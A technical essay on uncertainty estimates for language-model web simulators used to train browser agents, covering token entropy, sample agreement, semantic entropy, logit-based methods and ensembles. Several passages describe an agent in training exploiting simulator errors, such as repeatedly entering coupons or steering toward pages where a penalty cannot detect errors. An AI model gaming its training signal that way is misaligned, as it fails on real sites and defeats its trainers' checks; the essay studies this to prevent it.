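# Uncertainty estimates for language-model world models as penalties on simulated web rollouts

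## Background: training web agents on simulated pages

A web agent is a program, built on a large language model, that operates a browser for a user. It reads pages, clicks, types and scrolls to complete tasks such as buying a hard disk or changing a delivery address. Reinforcement learning can improve the agent by having it attempt many tasks and making the actions it took in rewarded attempts more likely. On live websites, these attempts are slow, expensive and sometimes harmful. Ding, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *DynaWeb* that an agent in training may make unwanted purchases or alter an account.

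Researchers have therefore built web world models, which are language models that take the current page and an action and predict the next page. The agent trains on these predictions, so its mistakes don't affect real accounts. However, a web world model (the simulator, for short) produces a plausible page even when the real site would respond differently. An agent that earns reward on such pages can pick up habits that fail on real sites. One defence, taken from older work on control and games, is to estimate the simulator's uncertainty about each page, then lower the reward of simulated attempts that pass through highly uncertain pages or cut those attempts short.

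### From one page to a rollout

Many agents read a page as an accessibility tree, a text outline with a line for each visible button, link, heading or text field. The tree for a shopping cart might list a field labelled "Coupon code", a button labelled "Apply" and the text "Total: $50". An action consists of an operation and its target, such as clicking "Apply".

The browser never displays most of the site's full state, which includes the shop's database. On the real site, an action changes this state, and the browser then shows the visible part of the result. The simulator receives only the visible page o_t, the action a_t and usually the task instruction, and it samples a next page o_{t+1} from these.

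A simulator can write out the next page in full or describe only what changes. In *Web Agents with World Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2024) argued for describing only the changes, because their page trees averaged about 4,000 tokens (word pieces) and a typical click alters a small part of the tree. Their pipeline matches the elements of two successive pages, lists those that the action added, deleted or updated, and has a language model turn the list into a short description, which the simulator learns to predict. On 200 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, their agent succeeded 22% of the time with these descriptions and 14.5% of the time with full-page predictions. Ding and colleagues also predict the change, then apply it to the old tree to get a complete new one.

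Because the simulator returns a complete page, the agent can read it and pick another action, and the simulator can then predict the next page. This loop runs until the agent stops or reaches a step limit. The resulting sequence of actions and pages is a rollout, in which only the first page is real. In *DynaWeb*, a language model then reads the finished rollout and returns a reward of 1 if the task looks complete and 0 otherwise, so the evidence for success also comes from the simulator. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats one-step prediction and multi-step simulation as separate levels of capability. The loop explains this distinction, since each page after the first inherits the errors of the pages before it.

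### Looking ahead, synthesizing data, reinforcement learning

The first systems used a simulator to look ahead before acting. WMA, an agent from Chae and colleagues, samples several candidate actions, predicts the outcome of each, scores the outcomes with a second model and executes the action with the highest-scoring outcome. WMA does not train the model that proposes the actions. With GPT-4o proposing actions and a limit of five actions per task, this selection step raised the success rate on WebArena from 12.8% to 16.6%.

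WebDreamer, which Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, follows the same pattern with a prompted language model as the simulator. They used simulation because many web actions, such as submitting an order, are irreversible, so an agent can't try them and then back up. On 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark on live sites, an agent without look-ahead succeeded on 26%, while WebDreamer succeeded on 37% when looking one step ahead. At two and three steps, its success rate fell to 32%. Gu and colleagues traced the drop mainly to proposed actions that were not available on the predicted page, and also to accumulating error. A difference of five tasks in 100 is small, though the explanation fits the way rollouts work.

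A simulator can also synthesize training data. It generates whole trajectories in advance, a filter keeps the good ones, and the agent learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning, the most demanding use, the simulator predicts the result of every action while the agent trains, so the pages it must predict depend on how the agent explores. *DynaWeb* works this way, and *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) extends the idea to a single model that simulates seven kinds of environment, including the web.

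The harm from a wrong page differs across these uses. A look-ahead agent that acts on a bad prediction sees the real page a moment later and can often recover. In data synthesis and reinforcement learning, the agent trains on the bad prediction without seeing the real page. In reinforcement learning, the agent also explores its way into situations absent from the simulator's training data, where the predictions diverge from anything a real site would do. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) calls this problem hallucination drift.

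### The expired coupon

Suppose the task is to buy headphones for less than $45, and the cart holds a pair at $50. The agent types a coupon code and clicks "Apply". The simulator predicts a cart with a 20% discount and a total of $40, the agent checks out, and the judge gives a reward of 1. The real site would have rejected the coupon as expired and left the total at $50.

Nothing in the predicted cart looks wrong. Early simulators often invented details like this. When Chae and colleagues sorted 50 wrong predictions by type, 42% contained elements that should not have been there, such as products the shop did not sell. The sample contained only errors, so it doesn't show how often predictions were wrong. The coupon step is also difficult to simulate because it changes the state of the site. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested seven frontier language models as simulators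 of environments and found that they were markedly less accurate on operations that change state than on those that don't.

One such page in one rollout does little damage, but training reinforces whatever earns reward, and after enough rollouts the agent will enter coupon codes at every checkout. This is model exploitation, in which a policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions) earns high simulated reward through errors in the simulator but would fail on the real site. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) gave an early description of it in simulated games. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial by Levine and colleagues, explains why the problem is systematic. Optimizing for high predicted reward pushes the policy towards unfamiliar states where the model overestimates reward.

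*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns the idea into a comparison between policies. Write J_sim(π) for the average reward of policy π in the simulator and J_real(π) for its average reward on the real site. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J_sim(π) > J_sim(π′) and J_real(π′) > J_real(π).

Suppose policy π enters the coupon and earns a reward of 1 in simulation but 0 in reality, while policy π′ searches for a cheaper pair and succeeds 70% of the time in both. Training in the simulator selects π, even though π′ does better in reality. The definition is symmetric, so it also covers a simulator that wrongly rejects valid coupons and teaches the agent to avoid them. Exploitation ordinarily means only the over-optimistic case, and the term is used that way below. It differs from reward hacking, where the flaw lies in the reward function, because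 here the judge correctly graded a page that the simulator got wrong.

### Penalties and stopping rules

An uncertainty penalty subtracts an amount from the rollout's reward in proportion to the simulator's estimated uncertainty. If R is the original reward, u_t the estimated uncertainty of the page predicted at step t, and λ a weight that the designer chooses, the agent trains on

R − λ(u_1 + u_2 + … + u_T).

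If λ = 1 and the pages of the cheaper-pair search have a total uncertainty of 0.05, that policy's reward after the penalty is 0.65. If the coupon rollout has a total uncertainty of 0.4, its reward falls from 1 to 0.6, and the two policies are ranked correctly. If its uncertainty is only 0.2, the coupon policy keeps 0.8 and still ranks first. For the penalty to work, the uncertainty must therefore be large enough on the inaccurate page, relative to the reward the error adds, and small enough on accurate pages.

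A stopping rule ends the rollout once estimated uncertainty passes a threshold, and the designer must then decide what reward to give the unfinished rollout. When reward arrives only at the end, as in *DynaWeb*, a rollout that stops at the coupon page has received none. Scoring it 0 treats every doubtful page as a failed task. Discarding it avoids teaching the agent something false, but the agent also learns nothing about that step. MOReL, an earlier method for learning from fixed datasets, takes a pessimistic approach and sends the policy from any highly uncertain transition into an absorbing state, which it cannot leave.

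Both devices need the simulator's uncertainty about the page, not the agent's uncertainty about what to do. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses the total uncertainty of an agent's run as a sum over turns, with one term for each action given the history and one for the observation that follows. The penalty concerns the observation term. An agent may be almost certain that it should click "Apply" while the result of the click is highly uncertain. *How Mobile World Model Guides GUI Agents?* (2026) reports that the entropy of agents' action choices, a measure of their spread, stays low overall in graphical-interface tasks. A gate based on action uncertainty would therefore seldom fire, even when the simulator is uncertain about the resulting page.

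### Missing knowledge and hidden state

A simulator can have two kinds of uncertainty about a page. One is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge and which more data can reduce. For example, a shop's checkout might ask for payment before the delivery address, with an identity check in between. A simulator whose training data contained no such flow can't reliably predict the next page, but training it on examples from that shop would fix this.

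Suppose the agent clicks "Add to cart" on a product whose stock level is stored on the server and not shown on the page. The same click on the same page can have different outcomes, and training the simulator on more pages will not help it predict which one will occur on a given visit. Uncertainty is aleatoric when the available information does not determine the outcome. *The GUI Is Not the State* (2026) calls this situation state aliasing and builds test pairs in which the visible observation and the action are identical and only the hidden state differs. *ScreenSearch* (2026) describes the same problem in desktop software, where nearly identical screens can hide different stages of a workflow.

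The standard way to separate aleatoric uncertainty (noise) from epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge) is to consider many models that all fit the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the identity in which the entropy of the models' averaged prediction equals the average entropy of their individual predictions (the aleatoric part) plus a term for how much the models disagree (the epistemic part). Suppose two models predict whether a coupon will work. If each gives it a 50% chance, the total entropy is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total still 1 bit, but about 0.53 bits come from disagreement. A deployed simulator is usually a single model, so its disagreement term is zero by construction, and uncertainty from missing knowledge is counted as aleatoric.

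The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the available information. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random until someone measures the physical state of the coin. Similarly, the coupon's expiry is aleatoric when a simulator receives only the cart page, but if the simulator also has the coupon's terms and today's date, a wrong prediction comes from a lack of knowledge. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that the common definitions contradict one another. They also cite experiments by Mucsányi and colleagues in which estimates of the two kinds had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. A signal labeled "epistemic" may therefore respond to much the same pages as one labeled "aleatoric".

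The distinction still matters for a penalty, because the two kinds do different harm. If 40% of coupons work on real sites and the simulator grants a discount in 40% of rollouts, the average reward for trying one is about right, and a penalty would only discourage a reasonable action. But hidden state can still let an agent exploit the simulator. An expired coupon stays expired on a real site, but a simulator that conditions only on the current page may draw a new outcome at each click once the rejection message has gone. Three independent tries at 40% yield a discount 78% of the time, so an agent can learn to keep clicking.

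A simulator that gives the discount a probability of 97% when the true share is 40% is worse. Its predictions barely vary, so its estimated uncertainty is close to zero and the page gets almost no penalty. The confidence signal therefore has to be tested for both calibration and discrimination. It is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the pages to which it gives 80% confidence are right, and it discriminates if wrong pages tend to get lower confidence than right ones. A signal can be calibrated without discriminating. If it reports the simulator's overall accuracy for every page, it is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the wrong pages, as Lin and colleagues observe of constant predictors in general.

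Uncertainty estimates can protect an agent that trains on simulated pages only if they identify badly predicted pages and if acting on them, through a penalty or a stopping rule, improves the trained agent. The first condition can be tested without training an agent, by comparing predicted pages with those that real sites return. Testing the second requires training one agent with the penalty or stopping rule and one without, then trying both on real sites. Estimates that meet the first condition may still fail the second. They may rank ordinary pages well but fail on the pages that optimization steers the agent toward, or a stopping rule may discard so many difficult but correct pages that the agent never learns to check out.

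## Signals from a single model: token probabilities and agreement between samples

When the simulator is a single language model, we can estimate its uncertainty about a page from the probabilities it assigned to the tokens it wrote, or from how much its output varies across repeated predictions of the same step. Lin and colleagues call token probabilities a white-box signal because they require access to the model's internals, and repeated sampling a black-box signal because it needs only the output text. Researchers developed both for question answering, where an answer is a phrase or a sentence. A web page is far longer and mostly copied from the page before it, which causes many of the difficulties below.

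### Token entropy and sequence confidence

A language model writes a page one token at a time. At position i it gives every entry v in its vocabulary a probability p_i(v), which depends on the current page, the action and the tokens already written. The token entropy at that position is

H_i = −Σ_v p_i(v) log p_i(v).

The entropy H_i is zero when a single token has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats. Averaging H_i over the n tokens of a page gives one number for the page.

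Sequence confidence uses only the tokens that the model wrote. If y_i is the token at position i, the sequence confidence is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

q = exp[(1/n) Σ_i log p_i(y_i)].

*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this number to filter the predictions of WorldEvolver, a world model for text games.

The two measures agree on average but not on individual pages. Suppose that, at the token that determines what happens to the coupon, the simulator assigns probability 0.7 to a word that starts a discount message, 0.2 to one that starts an "expired" message and 0.1 to one that starts a login page. The token entropy is 0.80 nats whichever word is drawn. The negative log probability of the drawn word is 0.36 if it starts the discount message and 2.30 if it starts the login page. A penalty based on sequence confidence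 is therefore smallest for the page with the highest probability, which in this case is the wrong page.

The geometric mean corrects for length. The joint probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so a page of 4,000 tokens at 0.999 each has a joint probability below 2%, even though the model is nearly sure of every token. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that dividing the log-probability by length amounts to assuming that long outputs are no more uncertain than short ones, and that this has little theoretical justification.

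### How copied text hides an uncertain change

Suppose a click changes one line of the cart, and the simulator writes four tokens of that line with a probability of 0.5 each and copies the other 36 tokens of a very short page at 0.999 each. The sequence confidence is about 0.93. With 396 copied tokens, it rises to about 0.99, although the changed line is as uncertain as before. On a page of 4,000 tokens, the average length of the trees in Chae and colleagues' work, it is 0.9983, compared with 0.9990 if every token had a probability of 0.999. Average token entropy also shrinks as the number of copied tokens grows.

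One remedy is to match the elements of the predicted page with those of the current page and average only over the tokens of new or altered elements, which gives 0.5 in the example at any page length. This misses errors of omission. If the coupon is valid but the simulator wrongly copies "Total: $50", no element has changed, so there is nothing to score. The designer can reduce this problem by always scoring certain lines, such as the total.

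The simulators of Chae and colleagues and of Ding and colleagues predict only the changes, so they leave out the copied text. *EvoBelief* (2026) goes further by predicting a short record with the expected outcome, the change that should become visible, whether the action is feasible and any "critical unknown". For the coupon, the critical unknown might be whether the code has expired. A designer can see from this what information is missing, but a penalty can't use it directly because it is a sentence rather than a number.

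Weighting is another option. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes two methods of this kind. TokenSAR weights each token by its relevance to the meaning of the text, as judged by a natural-language-inference model (a model that decides whether one text follows from another). CoT-UQ has a language model pick out keywords and gives weight to their tokens. With weights w_i, the confidence becomes

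q_w = exp[Σ_i w_i log p_i(y_i) / Σ_i w_i].

If the four doubtful tokens have weight 1 and each copied token has weight 0.01, q_w is 0.53 on the page of 40 tokens and 0.71 on the page of 400. This is a large improvement, but the 396 small weights still add up to almost as much as the four large ones. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by averaging only over the K least reliable tokens of a response, so extra copied text makes no difference.

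Even a score restricted to the changed text can be too high, because each token's probability depends on the tokens before it. Once the simulator has written "Coupon applied", the discount line and the new total are almost certain to follow. A change of 20 tokens may then contain only one uncertain token, the one that determined whether the coupon was accepted. If that token had a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.999, the sequence confidence of the change is 0.98.

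### Reading the outcome from one token

A designer can avoid averaging altogether by having the simulator state the outcome first. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, do this in a simulator of machine-learning programs, whose first output token names the type of error, if any. A web simulator could begin with a label from a closed list C, such as "accepted", "rejected" or "login required", and then write the page. The confidence is the probability of the likeliest label, rescaled so that the labels sum to one:

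p_max = max_{c ∈ C} p(c) / Σ_{c′ ∈ C} p(c′).

If the three labels have probabilities of 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09, with the remaining 0.10 on other tokens, rescaling gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the confidence is 0.7. This takes one extra token per page and does not depend on the page's length.

The simulator must write the label before any text that reveals the outcome. If the designer instead reads the probability of the new total further down the page, that total will look certain, because the simulator has already written that the coupon worked. The list of labels must also cover the possible outcomes. A page that asks the user to prove they are human has no label here, and its probability may appear only in the 0.10 that rescaling discards. The label also doesn't cover the page's details, so a page correctly labelled "accepted" can still show the wrong total.

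### Agreement between samples and semantic entropy

Agreement between samples began as a way to get better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model solve each problem up to 40 times, with random variation in its reasoning, and took a majority vote over the final answers. With PaLM-540B, this raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Weighting each vote by the sequence confidence of its solution did not help (74.1%), because the model gave right and wrong solutions nearly the same confidence, an early sign that sequence confidence can discriminate poorly on long outputs.

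*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) writes the vote with an explicit step, Extract, that takes the answer out of each sampled text. With M sampled pages y_1, …, y_M, the share that backs the winning answer serves as an uncertainty signal:

A = max_a (1/M) Σ_m 1[Extract(y_m) = a],

where the bracket counts 1 if sample m gives answer a and 0 otherwise. Suppose the simulator predicts the page after "Apply" ten times. Seven of the pages show a discount, two report an expired coupon and one asks the user to log in. The agreement is 0.7.

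Semantic entropy also takes account of how the other samples divide. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it because ordinary entropy treats different wordings as different answers. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94 nats, the same as if the second answer had been "Rome". Grouping the two answers that mean Paris brings it down to 0.33. In general, if p(c) is the total probability of all outputs with meaning c, the semantic entropy is

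SE = −Σ_c p(c) log p(c).

The original method adds up sequence probabilities within each group. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a discrete version that uses only the share of samples in each group. It performed about as well and works with closed models that don't reveal probabilities. For the ten coupon pages, it gives

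−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80 nats.

If the three minority pages had shown three different outcomes, the agreement would still be 0.7, but the entropy would rise to 0.94.

Farquhar and colleagues tested how well several signals rank wrong answers above right ones. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give 0.5. Across 30 combinations of question set and model, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, and entropy over wordings averaged 0.69. Grouping by meaning therefore helped, but the answers were single sentences, so the gain could be a different size on web pages.

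Sampling takes a lot of compute and gives imprecise estimates. With ten samples per step, a rollout of ten steps takes 100 page predictions instead of ten. Even then, an agreement of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.14, and an outcome with a probability of 5% is missing from all ten samples about 60% of the time.

### When two simulated pages count as the same

Agreement and semantic entropy both depend on a rule for deciding whether two pages are equivalent. If the rule is so strict that every page forms its own group, the ten coupon samples have an agreement of 0.1 and an entropy of 2.30 nats. If the rule only checks whether each page is still a cart page, nine samples fall into one group and the entropy is 0.33 nats.

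The rule that needs the least computation compares the accessibility trees. A program matches lines by type and text, ignoring order and internal identifiers, and computes the share of distinct lines that appear in both trees. This share counts every line equally, although some lines matter far more than others. Two 200-line carts that differ in three lines, one showing a discount and the other an "expired" message, share 197 of 203 distinct lines, or 97%. Two carts that both show the discount but recommend eight different products share 192 of 208, or 92%. The carts with opposite outcomes therefore score as more alike than the carts with the same outcome.

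Field extraction compares only the facts that matter, such as the type of page, the message and the total. Zhang and colleagues' WorldEvolver breaks each observation into triples such as ("fridge 1", "is", "open") and compares those instead of the wording. *World Agent* (2026) compares predictions field by field with the output of an exact engine in one of its tests, and needs no judge model there. The method gives clear answers, but someone has to choose the fields, and fields chosen for a shop are useless on a forum.

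A judge model is more flexible. Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent if an inference model finds that each follows from the other. They checked the rule by hand on 300 outputs and found it right 92.7% of the time on one question set and 95.5% on another. Farquhar and colleagues prompted GPT-3.5 to make the same judgment. In one of their examples, the method separated answers that gave a full date from answers that gave only the year, so it reported uncertainty that didn't matter. This error often arises with web pages. A cart page with one extra recommendation implies everything on the same page without it, but not the reverse, so a two-way test separates them. A judge of pages should also see the task and answer a narrower question, such as whether the two pages leave the agent equally close to finishing.

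For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues estimated uncertainty one fact at a time. They split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times, and they averaged the semantic entropy over a claim's questions to get the claim's uncertainty. For the coupon page, one question would be "What total does the cart show?" This gives an estimate for each fact but requires many more model calls. The penalty must still be a single number for the page, and averaging over all the page's facts would bring back the dilution.

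### Temperature and truncation

The sampling temperature T also affects the result, because it changes each token probability p to a value proportional to p^(1/T). Low temperatures therefore favour the most likely tokens. If one token decides the coupon outcome with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 at T = 1, these become 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats. At T = 2 they become 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20, and the entropy rises to 1.02 nats. A threshold chosen at one temperature therefore can't be reused at another.

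The best sampling temperature depends on the purpose. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy best separated right from wrong answers at a temperature of 0.5, because higher values made the samples more varied but less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues sampled at 1 and found the method fairly insensitive to such details. They took the answer under test from a separate sample at 0.1. A web simulator could do the same, generating the page the agent sees at a low temperature and the samples used to measure uncertainty at a higher one.

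Many systems also truncate the distribution before sampling. Nucleus sampling at 0.9 keeps only the most likely tokens that together reach a probability of 0.9. In the coupon example, the words for the discount and the "expired" message add up to exactly 0.9, so the login page never appears in a sample. Rare outcomes are often the ones a designer wants to know about, so it is better to draw samples without truncation when measuring uncertainty.

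### Harmless variety and repeated errors

Uncertainty can be high even when the simulated page is good. After a successful purchase, a shop shows an unpredictable order number. If the number has eight digits and the model writes each as a separate token, they contribute 18.4 nats of entropy, compared with 0.80 for the coupon decision. A penalty based on total token entropy would then be largest when the agent completes the purchase. Averaging only over the least reliable tokens makes this worse, because it selects those digits. Measuring agreement between samples works better, provided that the equivalence rule ignores order numbers.

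The opposite failure, where the samples agree on a wrong prediction, is more serious for a penalty. If the simulator has wrongly learned that coupons always work, all ten samples show a discount, so the agreement is 1 and the semantic entropy is 0. More samples can't help, because they all come from the same model. *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024) shows that the semantic entropy of a single model is exactly the aleatoric part of the uncertainty, which comes from noise, so it leaves out the part that comes from missing knowledge.

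Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, called an error self-consistent if the model's most likely answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Across four models and two question sets, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors.

Part of that drop follows from the definition, since the test keeps only errors on which every sample agrees. But token probabilities did little better on these errors, at 0.46 to 0.63. P(True), which asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True", reached 0.53 to 0.75. As models grew, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or increased slightly. A larger share of a stronger simulator's remaining errors may therefore be ones that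 sampling can't detect. Tan and colleagues also found that different models rarely share these errors, which favours ensembles.

Training against a penalty makes the problem worse. An agent that loses reward on pages where the samples disagree will move to pages where they agree, including pages that the simulator gets wrong in the same way each time.

### Separating ignorance from ambiguity with logits

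Ma and colleagues try to estimate the epistemic part of the uncertainty from a single model. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities using only the differences between them. Logits of 20 and 18 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of 30 and 28. Ma and colleagues argue that this conversion discards useful information, because large logits mean that the model was trained on many similar cases. A low probability can mean that the model has learned several good continuations or that it has learned none, and they use the size of the logits to tell these apart.

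Their method, LogTokU, takes the K largest logits α_1, …, α_K at a position and treats them as amounts of evidence for a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. With α_0 for their sum and ψ for the digamma function (the derivative of the log of the gamma function), the two uncertainties are

AU = −Σ_k (α_k/α_0) [ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(α_0 + 1)]

EU = K / Σ_k (α_k + 1).

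AU, the aleatoric part, is high when the evidence is spread evenly over the candidates. EU, the epistemic part, is high when there is little evidence in total. EU is 0.050 for the pair 20 and 18 and 0.033 for 30 and 28, even though the token probabilities are the same for both pairs. AU works less well here, because it is about 0.68 nats for both pairs, close to the entropy of a fair coin, although the model would choose the first token 88% of the time.

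One objection to using logits to measure knowledge is that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities and the training loss unchanged, so the loss doesn't fix the size of the logits. Ma and colleagues reply that training constrains their size in practice, and they rewrite the loss to include a term that does so. But the rewritten loss is still the same function, and its total doesn't change when all the logits shift together. Whether logits measure knowledge therefore has to be tested experimentally. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, LogTokU had an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for token entropy and 0.49 to 0.63 for semantic entropy. This is encouraging because misconceptions are a natural source of errors that repeat in every sample.

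To score a whole response, they rate each token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU), so a token counts as unreliable only if both uncertainties are high. This could be the wrong choice for simulated pages. The coupon that always works may be one strong candidate with little evidence behind it, which gives a low AU and a high EU. The formula would rate it as fairly reliable, and a penalty that used EU alone would be more likely to catch it. The method also needs access to logits. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends it to closed models by training a second model to reproduce their responses and reading that model's logits, but it is unclear whether the second model has the same gaps in knowledge as the original.

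### Confidence and beliefs stated in words

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *WebUncertainty*, carry the same two-part split over to web agents without using logits. Their agent proposes K actions and states a confidence c_i between 0 and 1 for each. With E for the average confidence and H for the entropy of the confidences after rescaling them to sum to one, divided by log K so that it lies between 0 and 1, they define

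EU = 1 − E and AU = H × E.

The agent searches over possible action sequences. When a second model scores a branch poorly, the branch's reward depends on epistemic uncertainty (EU) and aleatoric uncertainty (AU). If both are high, the reward is −5. If only EU is high, the reward is −1 and the search backtracks. If only AU is high, the branch keeps its score and the search tries other actions from the same page.

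With GPT-4-Turbo, the agent succeeded on 46.9% of WebArena's 812 tasks, while the best earlier agent in the comparison succeeded on 43.1%. With the weaker Qwen-Max model, removing the action-uncertainty component lowered the success rate by 3.4 points on WebArena and 9.3 points on 129 tasks from live sites. These drops show that the component as a whole helped, but not whether splitting the uncertainty in two was better than using one confidence score.

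WebUncertainty rates the agent's actions, and its formulas don't transfer to the simulator's pages. Several actions can be good at once, so their confidences can all be high or all be low. Possible next pages exclude one another, so the probabilities of K pages must sum to one and always average 1/K. With three outcomes, EU would be 2/3 whether the simulator gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 or 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. Stated confidence may also be a weak signal. In tests on agent runs, Lin and colleagues found that it did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the current step number.

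Other work from 2026 has the simulator state what it knows about the hidden state of the environment. Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents*, argue that sampled futures mix two things together, namely uncertainty about the present state and randomness in what happens next. Their world models keep a belief, which is a probability for each possible current state s given everything observed and done so far:

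b_t(s) = P(s | o_1, …, o_t, a_1, …, a_{t−1}).

The agent can query this belief directly as well as simulate an action. In a household text game, for example, every place where an egg might be starts with the same probability. When the agent looks in the fridge and finds no egg, the program sets the fridge's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

Kumar and colleagues tested three language models on three text games. Agents that combined belief queries with a check on whether an action was valid outperformed the plain agent in every case. A version that recorded past observations without probabilities for unseen objects did worse, so better memory alone does not explain the gain. When some locations were more likely than others, agents given the actual probabilities finished tasks in fewer steps than agents given only a list of possible places. These results show that an accurate belief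 helps an agent act. But the researchers wrote the beliefs and update rules by hand for each game, so it remains unclear how a simulator of arbitrary websites would learn accurate beliefs.

If the simulator kept a belief about whether a coupon is valid, the agent could not get a rejected coupon accepted in simulated training by clicking again. For example, the belief might assign probability 0.7 to the coupon being valid and 0.3 to it having expired. The first simulated rejection moves the belief to "expired", and every later click fails as it would on the real site. The entropy of the belief, 0.61 nats before the first click and zero after the rejection, could also serve as the uncertainty in a penalty. But this entropy is reliable only if the belief is accurate. A simulator that wrongly assigns probability 0.97 to the coupon being valid has an entropy of just 0.13 nats.

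## Ensembles of prompts, adapters and models: what they add and what they cost

The designer needs a second model's predictions to find an error that a simulator repeats in every sample, such as the coupon that always works. The second model can learn the same task from different starting weights, a different order of examples or different data. Both models will learn the same prediction if the training data make clear what the next page looks like. But if the data contain almost no rejected coupons, each model has to generalize from other cases and they may do so differently, so disagreement between them is a sign of missing knowledge.

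*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) shows that resampling is poor at detecting confident errors. When a model gave an answer a probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better (0.686 and 0.732), so a single model's probabilities held some information that its samples did not.

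### Splitting the entropy

Let K members of an ensemble give probabilities p_1(c), …, p_K(c) to each outcome c, and let p̄(c) be their average. In symbols, the split of total entropy into average member entropy and disagreement is

H(p̄) = (1/K) Σ_k H(p_k) + MI.

The disagreement term, MI, is the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of member. It measures how much knowing which member made the prediction would help in guessing the outcome, and it is zero when all members give the same probabilities.

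The simulator gives the discount a probability of 0.97 when the true share is 0.40. If a second ensemble member gives it 0.10, the average is 0.535, with an entropy of 0.69 nats. The members' own entropies are 0.13 and 0.33, which average 0.23, so the mutual information is 0.46. A penalty based on the simulator's own entropy would be small, while one based on mutual information would be large. If the second member had given the discount 0.90, the mutual information would be only 0.01, although both members would be badly wrong. If both had given the true 0.40, the mutual information would rightly be zero.

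*Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) computes mutual information at every token, conditioning each ensemble member on the same preceding text. For a simulated page, computing it only at the outcome label is safer, because later tokens mostly follow from the outcome already written.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, object to treating the average member entropy as pure noise, because it also contains whatever ignorance the members have in common. They work with the loss instead. If L̄ is the members' average loss, L_pool the loss of their pooled prediction and E the lowest loss that any predictor could reach, then

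L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_pool) + (L_pool − E).

The spread, L̄ − L_pool, is the part of the members' error that shows up as disagreement. The remainder, L_pool − E, is hidden. Across 72 comparisons of public models, the spread shrank by roughly 24% to 37% for a tenfold increase in parameters. The hidden part shrank faster, so disagreement accounted for a larger share of the error in larger models, though the size of that trend depends on an uncertain estimate of E. A penalty weight λ tuned on a small simulator will therefore need retuning on a larger one.

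Training several full models is expensive, and the same budget could train one larger simulator instead. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues matched ensembles and single models by total parameters or training compute, most ensembles had higher loss than the single models. Researchers in control and games could afford ensembles because their dynamics models were small. Language models are larger, so designers who use them look for cheaper ensemble members.

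### Varying the prompt

The ensemble that requires the fewest resources is one simulator with several prompts. The designer rewords the instruction or reorders the possible outcomes, then compares the predictions. All the weights stay the same, so a false prediction that doesn't depend on wording, such as that the coupon always works, appears under every prompt. Changing the prompt can only expose predictions that depend on presentation, such as on which outcome is listed first.

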